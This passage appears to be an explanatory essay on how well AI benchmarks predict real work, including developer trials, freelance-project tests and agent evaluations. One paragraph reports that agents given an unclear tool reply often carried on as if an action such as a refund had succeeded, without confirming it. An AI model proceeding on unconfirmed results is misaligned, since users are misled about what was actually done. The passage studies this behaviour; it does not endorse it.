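Agent benchmarks don't reliably predict one another either. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) compares published rank correlations with a threshold of 0.85. Correlations across six varied agent benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. Another study reported correlations of 0.69 for its planning track, which had 20 entries, and −0.13 for its execution track, which had 13. With so few entries, the second figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45, so it shows only a lack of strong agreement.

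### Developers, deliverables and freelance projects

Studies of actual work can measure usefulness more directly than benchmarks can. METR's 2025 trial randomly assigned real tasks to be done with or without AI. The 16 experienced developers, working on open-source projects they knew well, took 19% longer when they could use AI. The best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, so the result surprised METR and other experts. METR now says that the gap between the benchmark's tests and the maintainers' judgments makes the result slightly less surprising.

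The trial measured people using AI assistants, rather than single answers or agents working alone. An agent that solves half the issues may still slow a developer down if reading and correcting its code takes longer than writing the code from scratch. The result is also old, and when METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many developers were reluctant to do tasks without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up by then.

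OpenAI's GDPval, also from 2025, covers 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's document, spreadsheet or other deliverable with one made by a professional, without knowing which is which. The model receives one request with any necessary files and submits one deliverable. It can use tools, but it can't ask the client questions or revise its work after feedback. In the first published results, the experts judged the best model's work to be as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons.

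The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, gave agents 240 complete freelance projects in areas such as design, architecture and video. Reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Both figures are more than a year old and are a poor guide to current models. But they come from the same autumn, and both tests use paid professional work. The difference between almost half and 2.5% shows how much estimates of automation depend on which jobs the testers choose and what they count as success.

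### What benchmarks leave out

Most benchmarks give the agent a clear request, fixed circumstances and nobody to consult. ARC Prize acknowledges that ARC-AGI-3, with its fixed rules and goals, lacks the open-endedness of the real world. Coding benchmarks built from old GitHub issues leave out the long discussions between contributors and maintainers that OpenAI describes.

*UserSWE* (2026) has a simulated user send further messages to a coding agent after the first request. Claude Fable 5.1 led the four leading agents after the first message. GPT-6 Astra was last through the third but had solved the most tasks by the eighth. The four finished between 76.4% and 81.9%, so their final order is not very important, but the change in order shows that the best agent for a single, complete request may not be the best for a longer exchange.

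Circumstances can also change while the agent is working. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 24 tasks, such as rebooking a disrupted train journey or reviewing expenses. In one version of each task, the agent had the correct information from the start. In another, it received an outdated detail and then an explicit correction, so the right final result was the same. Of the 360 combinations of model and task, 52 succeeded in the first version but failed in the second, and 20 did the reverse. The agents attempted each version once, so some of these differences are due to chance, but chance alone would produce about as many in each direction.

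The researchers also made some actions return an unclear reply, such as one that left it uncertain whether a refund had gone through. On the 12 tasks that involved such actions, the agents succeeded in 70 of 180 runs with normal replies. With an unclear reply, they succeeded in 67 of 180 runs if the action had taken effect, but in only 14 of 180 if it had not. In about three-quarters of the runs with an unclear reply, the agents neither confirmed what had happened nor successfully tried again. Many seem to have carried on as if the action had worked. The researchers did not test the leading commercial models, which may handle unclear replies better.

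Maintenance is harder to test because the extra work caused by poor code appears months later. The code-quality complaints in METR's study are an early sign of this, since code that ignores a project's standards is harder for the next person to change. A direct test would have other programmers or agents extend the agent's code and measure how much longer this takes than extending a human's.

### Ranking models, estimating automation and judging danger

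Single-turn tests often rank models well enough to discard weak candidates or follow progress during training. They work best when the questions resemble the intended work and someone regularly checks the predictions against new agent results. If the remaining candidates are within about five points of each other, a buyer should run them as agents on the kind of task they will do, in the harness the buyer will use.

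To estimate how much work an agent can automate, a company needs to know the agent's success rate and how long its work takes to check. Rankings provide neither. Suppose an agent attempts 100 issues, 80 of its patches pass the tests, and a maintainer would merge 40 of those. If each review takes 10 minutes, reviewing all 80 takes about 13 hours. If the 40 good patches would each have taken an hour to write, the agent saves about 27 hours after reviewing. If they would each have taken 15 minutes, it saves 10 hours of writing but adds 13 hours of reviewing. The benchmark score is 80% in both cases. A company therefore needs a trial on its own work, in which the people who normally approve such work judge the results and record their time.

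Predicted scores are least suitable for judging danger. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow when a new model differs from those used to build the predictor, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that their method can't reliably predict the scores of a model with no close counterpart. A model with an unexpected new ability is such a case. Typical errors of four or five points also matter much more here, because a model that can break into 4% of well-defended networks poses a very different risk from one that can't break into any. A sudden rise in scores on inexpensive tests is a good reason to begin a full investigation early, but testers can only find out whether a model can carry out an attack by giving it the tools and letting it try in a sealed environment.
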